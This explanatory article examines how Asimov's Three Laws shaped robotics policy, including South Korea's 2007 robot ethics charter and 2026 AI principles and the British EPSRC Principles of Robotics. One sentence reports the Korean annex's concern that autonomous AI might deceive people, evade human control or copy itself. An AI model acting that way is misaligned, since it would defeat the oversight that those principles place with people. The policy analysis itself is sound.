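# Asimov's Three Laws in robotics policy: the South Korean charter, the British principles and the European Parliament resolution

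## What do Asimov's Three Laws say, and whom could they bind?

The Three Laws of Robotics are rules of conduct for robots that the American writer Isaac Asimov devised for his science fiction in the early 1940s. In the stories, engineers build the laws into robots' brains as a safety feature. People who write about real robots have quoted the laws ever since, and between 2007 and 2017 a South Korean ministry, two British research councils and the European Parliament each produced or sponsored a text on robots that took a position on them. Anyone who wants to use the laws in policy has to decide whether a rule about robots binds the machine or the people who design, sell and use it.

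In plain words, and in order of priority, the laws are these:

1. A robot must not hurt a human being, and must not let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must do what human beings tell it to do, unless that would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless that would break the First Law or the Second.

The laws are ranked: avoiding harm to humans comes before obedience, and obedience comes before the robot's own survival. A robot must therefore refuse an order to attack somebody, but must generally accept an order to let itself be taken apart. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a long analysis of the stories for computing professionals, Clarke (1993) adds that the First Law stops anyone from using a robot as an accomplice in murder or suicide.

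The First Law appeared alone in the story "Liar!" in May 1941. All three laws followed in "Runaround", on page 100 of the March 1942 issue of *Astounding Science-Fiction*, according to the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Law of Robotics*. SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics* recounts that Asimov credited the magazine's editor, John W. Campbell, with formulating all three in a conversation in December 1940, while Campbell felt that they were already implicit in Asimov's earlier robot stories.

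Asimov added the Zeroth Law in the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), more than forty years after the first three, though he had hinted at it in a 1950 story. It forbids a robot to harm humanity, or to let humanity come to harm by doing nothing, and is numbered zero because it ranks above the other laws. It also creates an exception to the First Law, which allows a robot to injure one person if the safety of humankind depends on it. A character in the novel objects that one can point to an injured person but not to an injured humanity. Clarke thinks the addition made the robots more paternalistic, since they now had to judge what was good for everybody.

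### How the laws fail in "Runaround"

*Runaround* (Asimov, 1942) is the first story to set out all three laws, and it is also about them going wrong. Two engineers, Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, are stranded at a mining station on Mercury. The photocell banks that shield them from the sun are failing, and they need selenium for the repair. Donovan sends a robot nicknamed Speedy to fetch some from a pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later Speedy has not come back, and Donovan's radio fixes show the robot circling the pool.

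Powell works out why. As the laws are written, any order, however trivial, outranks self-protection. In the robot's brain, though, each law creates what Powell calls a potential, a push whose strength can vary. Speedy is as expensive as a battleship, so the manufacturer has strengthened the Third Law in this model. Donovan gave the order casually, with no hint that two lives depended on it, so the push from the Second Law is weak. Carbon monoxide near the pool corrodes iron, and the push to retreat grows as Speedy gets closer. At some distance the two pushes are equal. Speedy advances when it is farther out than that and backs away when it is closer. The points of balance form a rough circle around the pool, and Speedy follows it, babbling Gilbert and Sullivan, without either fetching the selenium or coming home.

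The engineers first try to increase the danger by throwing jars of oxalic acid behind the robot. The acid breaks down in the heat and gives off more carbon monoxide. Speedy retreats, but only to a new point of balance, and drifts back as the gas clears. Changing the strength of either the order or the danger only moves the circle in which he is stuck. So Powell walks out into the sunlight, too far to get back alone, and calls for help. An older robot comes first, against his direct order to stay away, because the First Law outranks the Second. Then Speedy recovers and carries him to the shade. Afterwards the men send Speedy to a different pool with orders to get the selenium at all costs, and the trip takes forty-two minutes.

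"It wasn't his fault," Powell says of Speedy, and in the story he is right. The robot's behaviour followed from its construction and its instructions. A company had decided to protect an expensive product more heavily than usual, and a user had been offhand about an urgent job. The Three Laws applied to the robot, so they covered neither decision.

Asimov wanted laws that would go wrong in interesting ways. Clarke describes them as primarily a literary device and quotes Asimov's remark that they held "just enough ambiguity" to supply the conflicts for new stories. Other plots depend on the laws' wording. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), officials remove the clause about inaction because robots keep "rescuing" workers from harmless doses of radiation. A robot without that clause could drop a heavy weight over a person, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then be free to let it fall.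 Reading the stories as a tested specification for safe machines mistakes their purpose, although Clarke is surely justified in looking in them for design problems.

### Rules for robots and rules for their designers

A rule's addressee is the person or thing that has to follow it. Asimov's laws are robot-directed rules because he addressed them to robots. A designer-directed rule is addressed to people, and the term covers those who make, sell, own or use robots as well as those who design them.

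The plainest part of the First Law is its ban on injuring a human. If that ban is addressed to a robot carrying linen along a hospital corridor, the robot itself has to act at the moment of danger. It has to tell a patient from a trolley, predict that its present path will end in a collision, judge whether a collision at that speed would count as an injury, and stop or turn.

Asimov's fiction shows problems with most of these steps. "Injury" might include hurt feelings, and Clarke cites a mind-reading robot that tries to avoid hurting people by telling them what they want to hear. "Human" is also hard to define. If a robot identifies humans by a programmed description, a narrow description leaves some people unprotected, and the conclusion in one of the later novels is that the laws "might be whatever those who design robots define them to be". Even a perfectly obedient robot therefore depends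 on someone else's decision about who counts as human. If the robot runs a patient over, a hospital can repair it or switch it off, but nobody can fine it or make it pay the patient's bills.

Give the same ban to people and most of the work moves to an earlier date. The designer has to limit the robot's speed, fit a sensor that cuts the motor, and test both. The seller has to warn buyers about places where the sensor works badly, and the hospital has to keep the robot out of them. None of this requires the robot to have a concept of injury. A court or an inspector can ask afterwards whether each of them did their part, and the answer need not follow the outcome: a manufacturer who skipped a required test has broken the rule even if no patient ever comes to harm. (The reverse case is messier, since product liability law can make a careful manufacturer pay too.)

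Asimov accepted something close to this reading. He wrote in a 1980 essay, which Inside Science quotes, that a robot should meet safety standards "as any other machine should". In *Isaac Asimov And The Three Laws*, a 1981 guest column for the home-computing magazine COMPUTE!, he argued that the laws apply to every tool. A knife has a handle so that people can hold it safely, a sharp edge so that it does its job, and tough material so that it lasts. Safety takes priority over sharpness, and both take priority over toughness. These are demands on the cutler, because a knife cannot follow rules.

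The comparison with a handle is weaker for the machines Asimov had in mind, which choose between courses of action. A handle can be made safe once, in the workshop, but the designer of a robot that moves among strangers cannot foresee every situation. The only way to comply with a rule for designers may then be to build in an instruction that the robot applies itself, such as "stop if anything warm comes within a metre". A rule for designers can thus include a rule for robots, but the designer is still responsible for the result, and programming the robot well does not transfer that obligation to it.

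Legal scholars who borrow Asimov's title have tended to address their laws to people rather than robots. Balkin (2016) argues in *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* that the real laws of robotics are the legal and policy principles for how people use robots and algorithms. Frank Pasquale, in Brooklyn Law School's *The New Laws*, proposes four new laws and directs them "toward the people building robots, not the robots themselves", partly because he finds "harm" too coarse a word for lawmaking. Self-driving vehicles could prevent many thousands of deaths but also put hundreds of thousands of drivers out of work, and the First Law doesn't help decide whether the lost jobs entitle a government to slow their adoption.

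### An early rewriting

Engineers had done the same some years before. The roboticist Alan Winfield collected sets of ethical principles in Robohub's *A round up of robotics and AI ethics* (2018) and notes that many of them respond directly to Asimov. The earliest he lists after Asimov's own is the "Three Laws of Responsible Robotics", by Robin Murphy, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, and David Woods, a specialist at Ohio State University in how people work with automated systems.

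Murphy and Woods (2009), in *Beyond Asimov*, raised a practical objection to the Three Laws and a legal one. Robots at the time could not have obeyed the laws, because they could not reliably recognise humans or follow open-ended speech. Machines have since become far better at both, so this objection has dated more than the legal one. Murphy and Woods pointed out that the law treats a robot as a product, and that after an accident people look for whoever set it up wrongly or failed to stop it. They thought this would be hard to change unless robots acquired a legal status of their own, somewhat as corporations have. Asimov's First Law makes the robot the responsible party for safety, but a product cannot be a responsible party.

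Under Murphy and Woods's replacement for the First Law, a human may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it, taken as one system, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. Their commentary says this involves a formal safety plan, recorders like an aircraft's black box, and robots that stop or return home when they lose their signal. They also name offenders, including a Carnegie Mellon University team that set out in 1995 to cross the United States in a self-driving car without getting all the permits. The authorities stopped the team in Kansas. Murphy and Woods saw such episodes as signs of a culture in which researchers would rather ask forgiveness than permission.

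In the other two laws, the robot is again the grammatical subject, as it is in Asimov's. The second is "A robot must respond to humans as appropriate for their roles." It drops the assumption that everything a human says to a robot is an order. A robot might ignore a hacker, or, if a person lacks the authority to make a request, ask for a superior to confirm it. The third says that a robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly to others and its self-protection is consistent with the first two laws.

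Only one of Murphy and Woods's three laws is addressed to people; the wording of the other two describes a robot. In their commentary, Murphy and Woods add that designers must build robots so that the interaction fits each person's role, and that those who ignore what is known about clumsy handovers of control violate an ethical obligation. They call their laws human-centred for this reason, which seems fair, but anyone who quotes the laws without the commentary loses much of the argument. The laws were also a proposal in a professional magazine, so following them was voluntary.

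### What kind of text can bind anyone

A rule addressed to the right people may still not bind them, because that depends on who issued it and in what form. A statute binds the people it covers, and courts enforce it. Lawyers use the term soft law for guidelines, codes and charters that no court enforces. Soft law can still have effects, for example when a funder makes a code a condition of its grants, a standards body copies it, or a legislature turns it into statute.

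In a government charter of this kind, a ministry states principles that the government would like companies and citizens to follow. The charter becomes enforceable only if someone with lawmaking power makes it so. A research council's principles are further from being law, because the council is a public body that funds research, mostly at universities. It can attach conditions to its funding, but it cannot regulate a company that sells robots.

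A parliamentary resolution is a statement of position that a parliament adopts by vote. It is not a statute, even though the same members vote on both. The distinction matters particularly in the European Union, where the Parliament generally cannot introduce legislation. It can ask the European Commission, the union's executive, to propose a law, but the Commission may decline if it gives reasons. Resolutions, like EU laws, usually open with recitals, which are clauses beginning "whereas" that give the reasons for what follows. Recitals impose no duties, though in a binding law they can help a court interpret the articles that follow. In a resolution, there may be no binding text to interpret.

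South Korea's industry ministry published its Robot Ethics Charter in 2007 as a draft, without legal force. The Principles of Robotics were drawn up at a 2010 workshop held by two British research councils, the EPSRC (engineering and physical sciences) and the AHRC (arts and humanities). They went online in 2011, according to Robohub, as advice that no court enforces. On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted its resolution on Civil Law Rules on Robotics, which asked the Commission to propose legislation but created no legal duties for robot makers or users.

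## Did South Korea plan to write the Three Laws into a government charter?

South Korea probably did not plan to write the Three Laws into a charter as a set. In March 2007 an official at the Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy suggested that a planned Robot Ethics Charter could reflect Asimov's laws, and journalists reported that it would. The draft the ministry published that year has one chapter resembling the first two laws. Most of the other chapters set out duties for people.

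### The announcements of 2007

On 7 March 2007, BBC News reported in *Robotic age poses ethical dilemma* that the charter would contain standards for users and manufacturers. The ministry said it was planning guidelines on "the roles and functions of robots" because it expected robots to develop strong intelligence soon. Its main concerns were human control over robots, the data robots collect, and illegal use. Park Hye-young, of the ministry's robot team, also worried that people might treat androids as wives or become addicted to them.

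According to the BBC, Park said that the guidelines could reflect the Three Laws. This is the BBC's paraphrase, and it describes a possibility rather than a plan. Five days later, TechCentral.ie's *Korea draws up robo-ethics charter* (2007) gave the ministry's list of contents, which included the ethics of users and standards for rebuilding and destroying robots. Human control is the only item in either report with an obvious counterpart in Asimov's laws.

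Press reports went further. The New York Sun's *S. Korea Mulls Ethics Code For Robots* called the charter "likely to be modeled on" Asimov's rules. In May, Reuters' *South Korean government outlines an ethical code that will protect robots* (2007) predicted that it would "likely follow" them. Neither outlet attributed the prediction to an official. Reuters did quote one, Shim Hak-bong, the head of the robot team, but his description of a code "for robots and robot users and manufacturers" leaves it unclear whether robots were to follow the code or merely be its subject. A news item in the journal *Industrial Robot*, *Robots face the law in South Korea* (2007), wrongly presented the code as rules "not for its citizens but for the robot population".

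The reports also conflict on who was drafting the text. The BBC described a team of five that included futurists and a science fiction writer, whereas Reuters described a task force of 12 scientists, doctors and psychologists. The ministry may have enlarged or replaced the team in the two months between the reports, but neither outlet mentions a change. The timetable also changed. In March the ministry was aiming for the end of the year, but by May Reuters expected the charter to appear online in early June and later in elementary school textbooks.

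### The seven chapters of the draft

Ju Il-yeop, who teaches police and security studies at Joongbu University, set out the draft charter in a table in *지능형 로봇에 대한 안전관리 발전방안* (2011), a Korean-language study of safety management for intelligent robots. The table's text column is headed "main content", so Ju may have condensed a longer document, and the draft charter may have included provisions that the table omits.

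| Chapter | Addressee | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal | None named | Affirm human-centred ethics so that humans and robots can prosper together |
| 2. Common principles | Humans and robots | Uphold the dignity of life, and the ethics of information and engineering, towards each other |
| 3. Human ethics | People | Judge and decide in a good way when making and using robots |
| 4. Robot ethics | Robots | As friends, helpers and companions that obey human commands, do not hurt humans |
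| 5. Manufacturer ethics | Manufacturers | Make robots that protect human dignity; take on duties of recycling and data protection |
| 6. User ethics | Users | Respect robots as friends of humans; do not illegally modify or misuse them |
| 7. Promise of implementation | National and local government | Take effective measures to put the charter into practice |

Chapter 4 combines the ban on injury in Asimov's First Law with the obedience required by his Second. It leaves out the First Law's clause about inaction, so a robot that watched a patient fall out of bed would not have violated it. It also puts obedience and harmlessness in the same sentence without Asimov's explicit ranking or any other rule for conflicts between them. A lawyer could argue from the grammar alone that the ban takes priority, since "must not hurt" is the command and obedience only describes what kind of companion the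 robot is. But that argument would depend heavily on the wording of one sentence in what may be a summary.

The charter also doesn't make self-protection a duty of the robot. Chapter 6 gives part of that duty to users by forbidding them to tamper with the machine. Reuters described the charter as protecting "robots from abuse", which suggests cruelty, but the Korean word in Ju's table, *namyong*, more naturally means misuse or excessive use. It is the usual term for the abuse of drugs or power. The instruction to respect robots as friends is harder to explain away, and Asimov's laws don't require this of people.

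The charter departs most from Asimov in the four chapters addressed only to people. A manufacturer can comply with a duty to recycle robots or protect data, and a ministry can check whether it has. Chapter 4 gives manufacturers no such duty. It specifies neither a test that a robot must pass before sale nor who would be responsible if a robot hurt someone.

### The Three Laws as product requirements

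South Korea's standards agency, then part of the Ministry of Knowledge Economy, found a more practical use for Asimov. In 2010, as Ju reports, it matched each of the Three Laws with things that a manufacturer could build:

- For the First Law, protecting humans, the requirements include collision avoidance, speeds that do not endanger people, and shapes without sharp edges or gaps that trap fingers. The agency also listed protection against electric shock and electromagnetic compatibility.
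- For the Second Law, obeying commands, an emergency stop takes priority over other operations, and people must find the robot easy to operate and maintain.
- For the Third Law, self-protection, the robot must be strong enough to survive knocks and falls, and its system and network must keep out unauthorised users.

An engineer can test all of these requirements, and the emergency stop preserves a little of Asimov's ranking because it overrides whatever else the robot is doing. But the requirements omit the most demanding parts of the laws. None would make a robot help someone in danger or refuse a harmful order from an authorised user. Network security is also hard to reconcile with the Second Law, since a secure robot has to refuse orders from most people.

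The ministry had already written standards of this kind. In 2006 it produced general safety rules and guidelines for service robots (robots that work outside manufacturing). Five more standards followed in 2008, covering electrical safety, automatic charging, the robot's outer shape, and its resistance to loads, drops and twisting. Ju thought the standards focused too much on physical safety and did little to prevent a robot from causing harm, whether deliberately or through a malfunction.

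Ju's own accident figures make the physical approach look better than that. Industrial robots killed 11 workers in South Korea between 2002 and 2009, nine of them in manufacturing. Typically, a worker stepped within reach of a running robot to free a stuck part. At one car-parts plant, a worker went in to remove a component that the robot's suction gripper had failed to lift, and the arm crushed the worker against the loading rack. Ju traces such accidents to workers' mistakes, missing guards and fences, and power left on. These are failures by employers, suppliers and workers, and a fence or a cut-off switch could have prevented many of the deaths.

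### Why the charter stalled

In 2008 the Ministry of Knowledge Economy, which had taken over from the industry ministry, held South Korea's first workshop on the ethics of intelligent robots, in Seoul. Participants agreed that research on robot ethics would help the industry last, and that the government should give weight to both technology and ethics. They could not agree on whether a robot is simply a machine that people make and use or something like a new species, or on whether it can have morality. They also did not agree on how a charter would relate to existing human norms, or how to take in the views of different religions, cultures and classes. According to Ju, they concluded that expert research and public agreement had to come first. The government postponed the charter, making it a medium- to long-term aim under its five-year plan for the robot industry.

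The delay made sense for the charter as drafted, since robots have a duty under chapter 4, and humans and robots are to respect each other under chapter 2. It made less sense for chapters 5 and 6, because a manufacturer can protect a customer's data whether or not a robot counts as a new species. The ministry could have issued the duties in those two chapters separately.

Ju, by contrast, thought the draft was too weak to guarantee safety and too focused on human interests. Ju said a future charter should consider giving robots rights to life and property and making them subject to criminal punishment. Ju also thought that armed robots had already made Asimov's laws much less meaningful. This last point is better supported than the case for robot rights, which depends on machines that equal or surpass humans. Ju's list of hazards from service robots also puts characters from *Terminator*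 films alongside reported deaths from drone strikes.

### A power to issue a charter

The *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act*, passed by South Korea's parliament in 2008, defines the charter in Article 2 as a code of conduct "for persons involved in the development, manufacture, and use" of intelligent robots. A chapter requiring robots to obey humans would fit that definition only if it were rewritten as an instruction to designers.

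Article 18 provides that the government "may" enact and promulgate such a charter, at least in the English text of the Act as amended to January 2016. It does not require a charter or set a deadline for one. Yet the government must take measures to spread the charter, and under Article 5 each five-year plan for the industry must address putting it into practice. An accompanying decree, which Ju summarises, required the minister to consult other ministries and robot organisations first and to publish any charter without delay.

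The Act as amended in October 2025, now under the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (2025), still has an Article 18 on the enactment of a charter. The decree of the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (2024) has articles on the charter's content and on a Robot Ethics Advisory Committee. These headings are not evidence that a charter exists. Ju wrote in 2011 that the matter was still under discussion, and there is no confirmed case of a later government using the power. An English text that circulates online as South Korea's "2012" charter is unverified, and quoting it as official would require confirmation from a government source.

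Parliament has been quicker to pass narrower rules. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Intelligent Robot Development and Promotion Act* records an amendment, in force since 17 November 2023, that set operating conditions for robots that move around outdoors. The Act now provides for safety certification of these robots and an obligation to buy insurance. The insurance rule is directed at designers, since a robot cannot buy insurance.

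### The AI principles of 2026

South Korea's broader work on ethics has moved from robots to artificial intelligence. Its AI Framework Act passed in January 2025 and came into force on 22 January 2026. The Act singles out "high-impact" systems, which could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in fields such as medical devices, transport and lending, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). Foreign AI companies operating in South Korea must appoint a local representative to deal with the government. The January 2026 version, under the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), includes articles on transparency, safety and the responsibilities of business operators, as well as penalties and fines.

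Article 27 of the same Act is the basis for a separate set of ethics principles, which revise guidelines from 2020. The ministry released a first draft in May 2026 and received 116 written comments. It then added accountability as a separate principle, as Choi Hyo-kyung (2026) reports in *과기정통부, AI 윤리원칙 6년 만에 손질*, and presented the second draft at a seminar on 14 August. A meeting of science and technology ministers approved the final version, according to Jeong Hyeon-jeong (2026) in *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 제정*, and the government announced it on 24 August.

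The final text, the South Korean government's *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026), is addressed to people throughout. Almost every sentence under its seven principles has "AI actors" as the subject, a term defined to cover individuals and organisations, including suppliers, users, public bodies and civil society. Under the safety principle, AI actors design and use AI so that it does not harm anyone's life, body, mental health or property. This is close to the First Law's ban on injury, but the duty falls on the people around the machine. Instead of the obedience required by the Second Law, suppliers provide ways to check, limit or stop a system, and users step in when necessary. An explanatory annex adds that users should not shift their responsibility onto the AI.

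The annex also raises the possibility that more autonomous systems will deceive people, evade human control or copy themselves. Even for these risks, it gives suppliers the job of preparing ways to prevent or limit the danger. The seven principles contain no duty to respect an AI system as a friend. Unlike Asimov, the government declined to rank its principles in advance, and recommended that when they conflict, those involved look for a balance that suits the case. This avoids the rigid hierarchy of the Three Laws but gives designers little help with hard choices.

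The principles have no legal force. In *Korea sets national principles for AI ethics* (Lee, 2026), Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs a centre for AI, data and policy at Gachon University, pointed out that there are no sanctions for ignoring them and called for more concrete codes for individual services. Choi Woo-seok, the ministry official responsible for AI safety and trust, argued at the August seminar that proper compliance would make further regulation unnecessary. In Money Today's *Draft of AI Ethics Principles Released*, Kim Kyung-hoon of the internet company Kakao worried that including the disclosure of training data in the principles would influence later legislation. The transparency principle in the final text does not mention training data.

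## Why did the British principles replace laws for robots with rules for people?

The British group wrote rules for people because its members thought a robot cannot be responsible for anything. They also doubted that Asimov's laws would work, but considered this objection less important. Their Principles of Robotics follow the outline of the Three Laws but apply to designers, sellers and users instead of robots.

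### The workshop in the New Forest

In September 2010 the two research councils gathered about 25 people at a hotel in the New Forest. Most were academics, in fields including robotics, AI, law, philosophy, psychology and the arts. The councils feared that the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson writes in her insider's account, *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016), that the councils had not asked for a document. The academics wanted something to show for their time, so they spent much of the last day writing one.

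In *Can robots be Three Laws safe?*, a blog post written during the workshop, Alan Winfield (2010) admits he had always insisted that Asimov's laws had "no value whatsoever". The workshop changed his mind, apparently because the laws had proved useful to argue with. The group had drafted five new "laws" for the designers and operators of robots.

Lilian Edwards, a specialist in technology law, explained the next day how this had come about. Unlike the people who design, buy, use and modify them, robots could not reason about commands in ordinary language. "So it is laws for roboticists we need - not for robots," Edwards (2010) wrote in *Edwards' Three Laws for Roboticists*, crediting Winfield with the point. She scribbled three laws on the back of an envelope, and a small group that included Winfield and Bryson worked on them and added two more. Murphy and Woods had turned the First Law into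 a duty on people a year earlier, but neither the blog posts nor the published principles mention their work.

By the time the text appeared in 2011, the "laws" had become "principles". Winfield (2011), in *Revisiting Asimov*, calls the wording a "negotiated compromise" and a first draft. The group had shown it to British roboticists in February and to a European robotics meeting in April. It first appeared in a journal six years later, when Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) reprinted it in *Principles of robotics* with only minor corrections.

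### The case against the Three Laws

Boden and colleagues begin, as Clarke had, by calling the laws fictional devices. That proves little, since a rule from a novel could still be good, but their practical objections are stronger. A robot cannot know every way a person might come to harm. It also cannot understand and obey every order, since people themselves get confused about instructions. Even the highly intelligent robots in the stories could get round the laws through loopholes.

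Better technology has weakened the objection about orders and the similar one from Murphy and Woods. Robots still cannot foresee every harm, but neither can humans. Rules for people also have loopholes, but a court can interpret a statute against someone who exploits one.

The group objected mainly on principle, because the Three Laws treat robots "as if they were people", whereas any real law must apply to the humans who design and use them. This objection would hold even if a robot understood every order perfectly, because it concerns who is answerable rather than what the machine can do.

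Winfield argued more cautiously that robots cannot have laws because they are not persons, "or at least not for the foreseeable future". This objection depends on a fact that might change. Bryson adds a moral argument that doesn't depend on that fact. People own robots, and owning a person is wrong, so nobody should build a robot that is a person. This position is firmer, but it doesn't settle what to do if somebody builds one anyway.

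### The five principles and what is left of Asimov

The group wrote each principle in a "semi-legal" version and a simpler one for the public. In outline:

1. Robots are tools with many uses. Nobody should design them only or mainly to kill or harm humans, except for national security.
2. Humans are the responsible agents. As far as is practicable, they should design and operate robots to comply with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy.
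3. Robots are products, and their designers should use processes that make them safe and secure.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Designers should not exploit vulnerable users by deceiving them, and should make it plain that the robot is a machine.
5. Every robot should have an identifiable person who is legally responsible for it.

According to Bryson, the first three principles were meant to correct Asimov's three laws. The First Law forbids a robot to injure anyone, while the first principle forbids a designer to make a robot whose main purpose is to injure people. The commentary compares robots with knives and farmers' guns, which most societies allow but control. A determined user could use almost any robot for violence, so the principle covers only what the robot is designed for. Edwards's draft said just "to kill". A reader of her blog objected that this would rule out automated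 abattoirs, and the final text specifies humans. Asimov's clause about allowing harm through inaction has no counterpart.

The British principles replace obedience to human orders with compliance with human law because, Bryson argues, even obeying implies moral agency, which a robot lacks. Boden and colleagues accept that hardly anyone deliberately builds a robot that breaks the law, but designers are not lawyers, and a robot that does its job as well as possible may intrude on somebody's rights. Users and owners have duties too. For example, a parent who buys a robot for a child may have to supervise how the child uses it.

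The principles replace the robot's self-protection with product safety, which protects people from the robot. The commentary relies on existing consumer protections, such as safety marks, standards and software testing, and calls for similar checks against hacking. The version on Edwards's envelope had kept a little more of Asimov, by allowing robots "a reasonable capacity to safeguard their integrity". The group deleted a phrase, presumably this one, that had secured the right of manufacturers or owners to build in "self-defence". The commentary's example of such self-defence is a robot that gives thieves or vandals taser shocks.

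Boden and colleagues conclude that no robot should be "armed" to protect itself. They note that this goes further than existing law, under which a court would ask whether the owner had committed a crime such as assault. But the ban appears only in the commentary. The third principle omits self-defence, so a designer who reads only the five principles will not learn of the ban.

The other two principles are not modelled on Asimov's laws. The fourth responds to the worry that a lonely person will become attached to a robot pet and that its manufacturer will then claim it has expensive needs. A robot may still give an impression of intelligence, as long as users can "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what it is. The group found this principle the hardest to word, and did not decide whether robots should carry visible bar codes or users should be able to look up a robot's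 functions in a database.

For the fifth principle, the group compared how Britain registers cars and dogs. Every car has a registered keeper, but in 2010 dog owners did not have to register. The group preferred the car model, because people harmed by a robot may want compensation as well as an end to the danger. It suggested a register of responsible persons, either for all robots or only for those that roam outdoors or work in places such as schools and hospitals. It also suggested a searchable online licence for each robot, naming its maker and the person who acquired it. Either would give an injured person a place to start, but neither would establish who was to blame. A designer and a user could still share the fault if the robot's design and the user's modifications both contributed to a malfunction.

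Partway through, the group added a "0th" rule, which states that robots could do society immense good and encourages responsible research. It became the first of seven messages to the robotics community. Unlike Asimov's Zeroth Law, it does not override the other rules, and the five principles are not ranked either.

Several of the other messages concern the field's reputation. Under these, roboticists should remember that bad practice hurts them all, address the public's obvious concerns, and contact journalists who publish false accounts. Bryson recalls that the government wanted to draw media attention towards the safety of robotics, while the academics insisted on the points about responsibility and deception. Because the text was intended partly to reassure the public, it was unlikely to propose much new law.

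### A patient who refuses treatment

The commentary on the second principle mentions a robot that monitors a vulnerable person day and night and sends the data to a hospital. Its designer has to balance the medical benefit against the person's privacy and right to make their own choices, such as refusing treatment. Boden and colleagues do not develop the case, so the details that follow are only an illustration.

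Suppose the robot brings a man his heart tablets, but he refuses them and tells it to go away. Under the First Law, the robot must not let him come to harm by doing nothing. If missing the dose is likely to harm him, the robot cannot obey his order to leave, because the First Law outranks the Second. It might plead with him or hide the tablets in his food. Holding him down could injure him, which the First Law also forbids, so the robot would have to weigh the harm of force against the harm of a missed dose, without considering his right to decide for himself.

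The principles place duties on people rather than on the robot. The designer has to anticipate that patients may refuse treatment and build a machine that accepts a refusal. It might stop after being told no once, and have an off-switch within the man's reach. The commentary suggests both off-switches and limits on how long data is kept. Someone must also decide whether the robot tells the hospital about the missed dose, which would protect his health but reduce his privacy. If he seems too confused to decide about treatment, a doctor or nurse has to judge whether he is, so the robot needs a way to call one. If the robot forces the tablets on him anyway, the designer, the hospital or both will be held responsible.

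The principles handle this case better than the First Law because they leave room for the patient's choice. But they do not settle how to strike the balance, whereas Asimov's ranking produces an answer, though a bad one in this case. *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception* (2017) identifies a tension between the privacy required by the second principle and the safety required by the third, and notes that the designers of a care robot may want it to help people live by their own choices.

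### Weapons, law and the word "tool"

In April 2016 a British society for AI research, the AISB, held a workshop in Sheffield to re-examine the principles, and the journal *Connection Science* published the commentaries the following year. A reader of Winfield's blog had already complained in 2011 that "national security" can mean anything, so that the first principle permits any military robot. Winfield replied that this was the part of the principles he was least happy with. Armed robots were already in use, and the group hoped that roboticists who worked on them would accept the principles as a whole if the first did not condemn their work.

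Bryson similarly writes that most of those present had pacifist wishes but were persuaded that opening with a rule everyone knew to be false would reduce their influence. She thinks the principle still makes the important point that robots should not be weapons in civil society. In a note added in 2023, she reads it as ruling out lethal robots in policing, because police may kill only in self-defence and a robot has no self to defend. But the principle doesn't mention the police, and a government could easily describe some police work as national security. Sharkey (2017), in *Why robots should not be delegated with the decision to kill*, challenged the principle's exception for national security on ethical and legal grounds. Winfield and Bryson defend the compromise as a way to win acceptance, which gives designers of military robots no guidance on what would be wrong to build.

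The philosopher Vincent Müller agreed with the general direction of the principles but thought that they confused legal obligations with ethical demands. Müller (2017), in *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, argues that readers may take a "should" as optional when the law already requires the action and punishes those who disobey. The confusion also prevents the principles from clearly setting out any demands beyond the law. He objects in particular to the phrase "as far as is practicable" in the second principle, since people must normally obey the law even when doing so is impracticable. He also notes that a robot built for research and never sold is not legally a product, and that the responsible "person" will often be a company.

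Edwards had answered part of this in 2010, when a reader asked what her laws added to existing law. She conceded that they added very little, apart from the two that the group had added. They were meant as a blueprint for designers and users, not lawyers, and "above all, to reassure the public". That purpose justifies restating the law in simpler words, but not qualifying it with "as far as is practicable". The qualifier makes some sense for privacy, where the commentary asks designers to strike a balance, but not for existing law in general. Müller's proposal to state the legal duties first and the ethical demands separately would have made the principles more useful to designers.

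A deeper disagreement was over the word "tool". In *Robots are not just tools*, Prescott (2017) objects that the text first calls robots "multi-use tools" and then "just tools", which would mean they couldn't also be anything else, such as companions. Tony Prescott chaired the Sheffield workshop and is also a director of a company that develops companion robots. He doubts that making a robot's machine nature obvious will stop people from bonding with it. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers a film of moving geometric shapes, and the viewers saw living beings, mostly people. Prescott also warns that a future robot might be able to suffer without its owners noticing, because they had learned to think of it as a tool.

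Prescott and Bryson disagree less about companionship than this suggests. Bryson argues that people become emotionally involved with fictional characters without being deceived, so a robot may not need to deceive anyone to comfort them. Prescott says much the same about the film of shapes. They differ over what robots could become. Bryson replies that an AI system is an artefact by definition, whatever its abilities, and that its makers are responsible for what they have made. But the fact that somebody made a robot doesn't settle whether it can suffer. Bryson allows that engineers might be able to build a robot that suffers, and says that doing so would be as unethical as fitting a car with faulty brakes. She therefore treats "robots are tools" partly as an instruction to designers. Prescott reads it as a statement of fact, which is too strong if it covers all future robots.

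Machines that learn create a more immediate problem. Edwards had herself written that robots differ from ordinary tools because they can move, act with some independence and learn. She asked whether a manufacturer could be negligent if it could not reasonably foresee what its robot would do after a few months in use. Another reader of Winfield's blog argued that responsibility for such a robot would be "smeared" across many people, and that the robot would need moral standards of its own. Winfield disagreed, arguing that designers must work harder to make more autonomous robots safe, but that a robot can be safe without being ethical, just as people expect pets to be safe without expecting them to make moral judgments.

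Safety can be hard to define, as Boddington (2017) shows in *EPSRC principles of robotics* with the example of a robot that helps hospital patients to drink. It never spills or scalds, and it prevents dehydration. But patients who drink more may wet the bed, and staff may respond by fitting catheters, which can leave patients permanently incontinent. Others may fall on the way to the toilet. The robot has worked as intended, and the harm comes from how the ward runs. Boddington concludes that naming a single responsible person may be unrealistic, and that designers and hospitals need to test such robots together on the ward. The commentary on the fifth principle allows for shared liability, so the example exposes a gap in the principles more than it refutes them. The gap is serious because neither a register nor a product test would reveal the problem.

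### Revision and the British Standard

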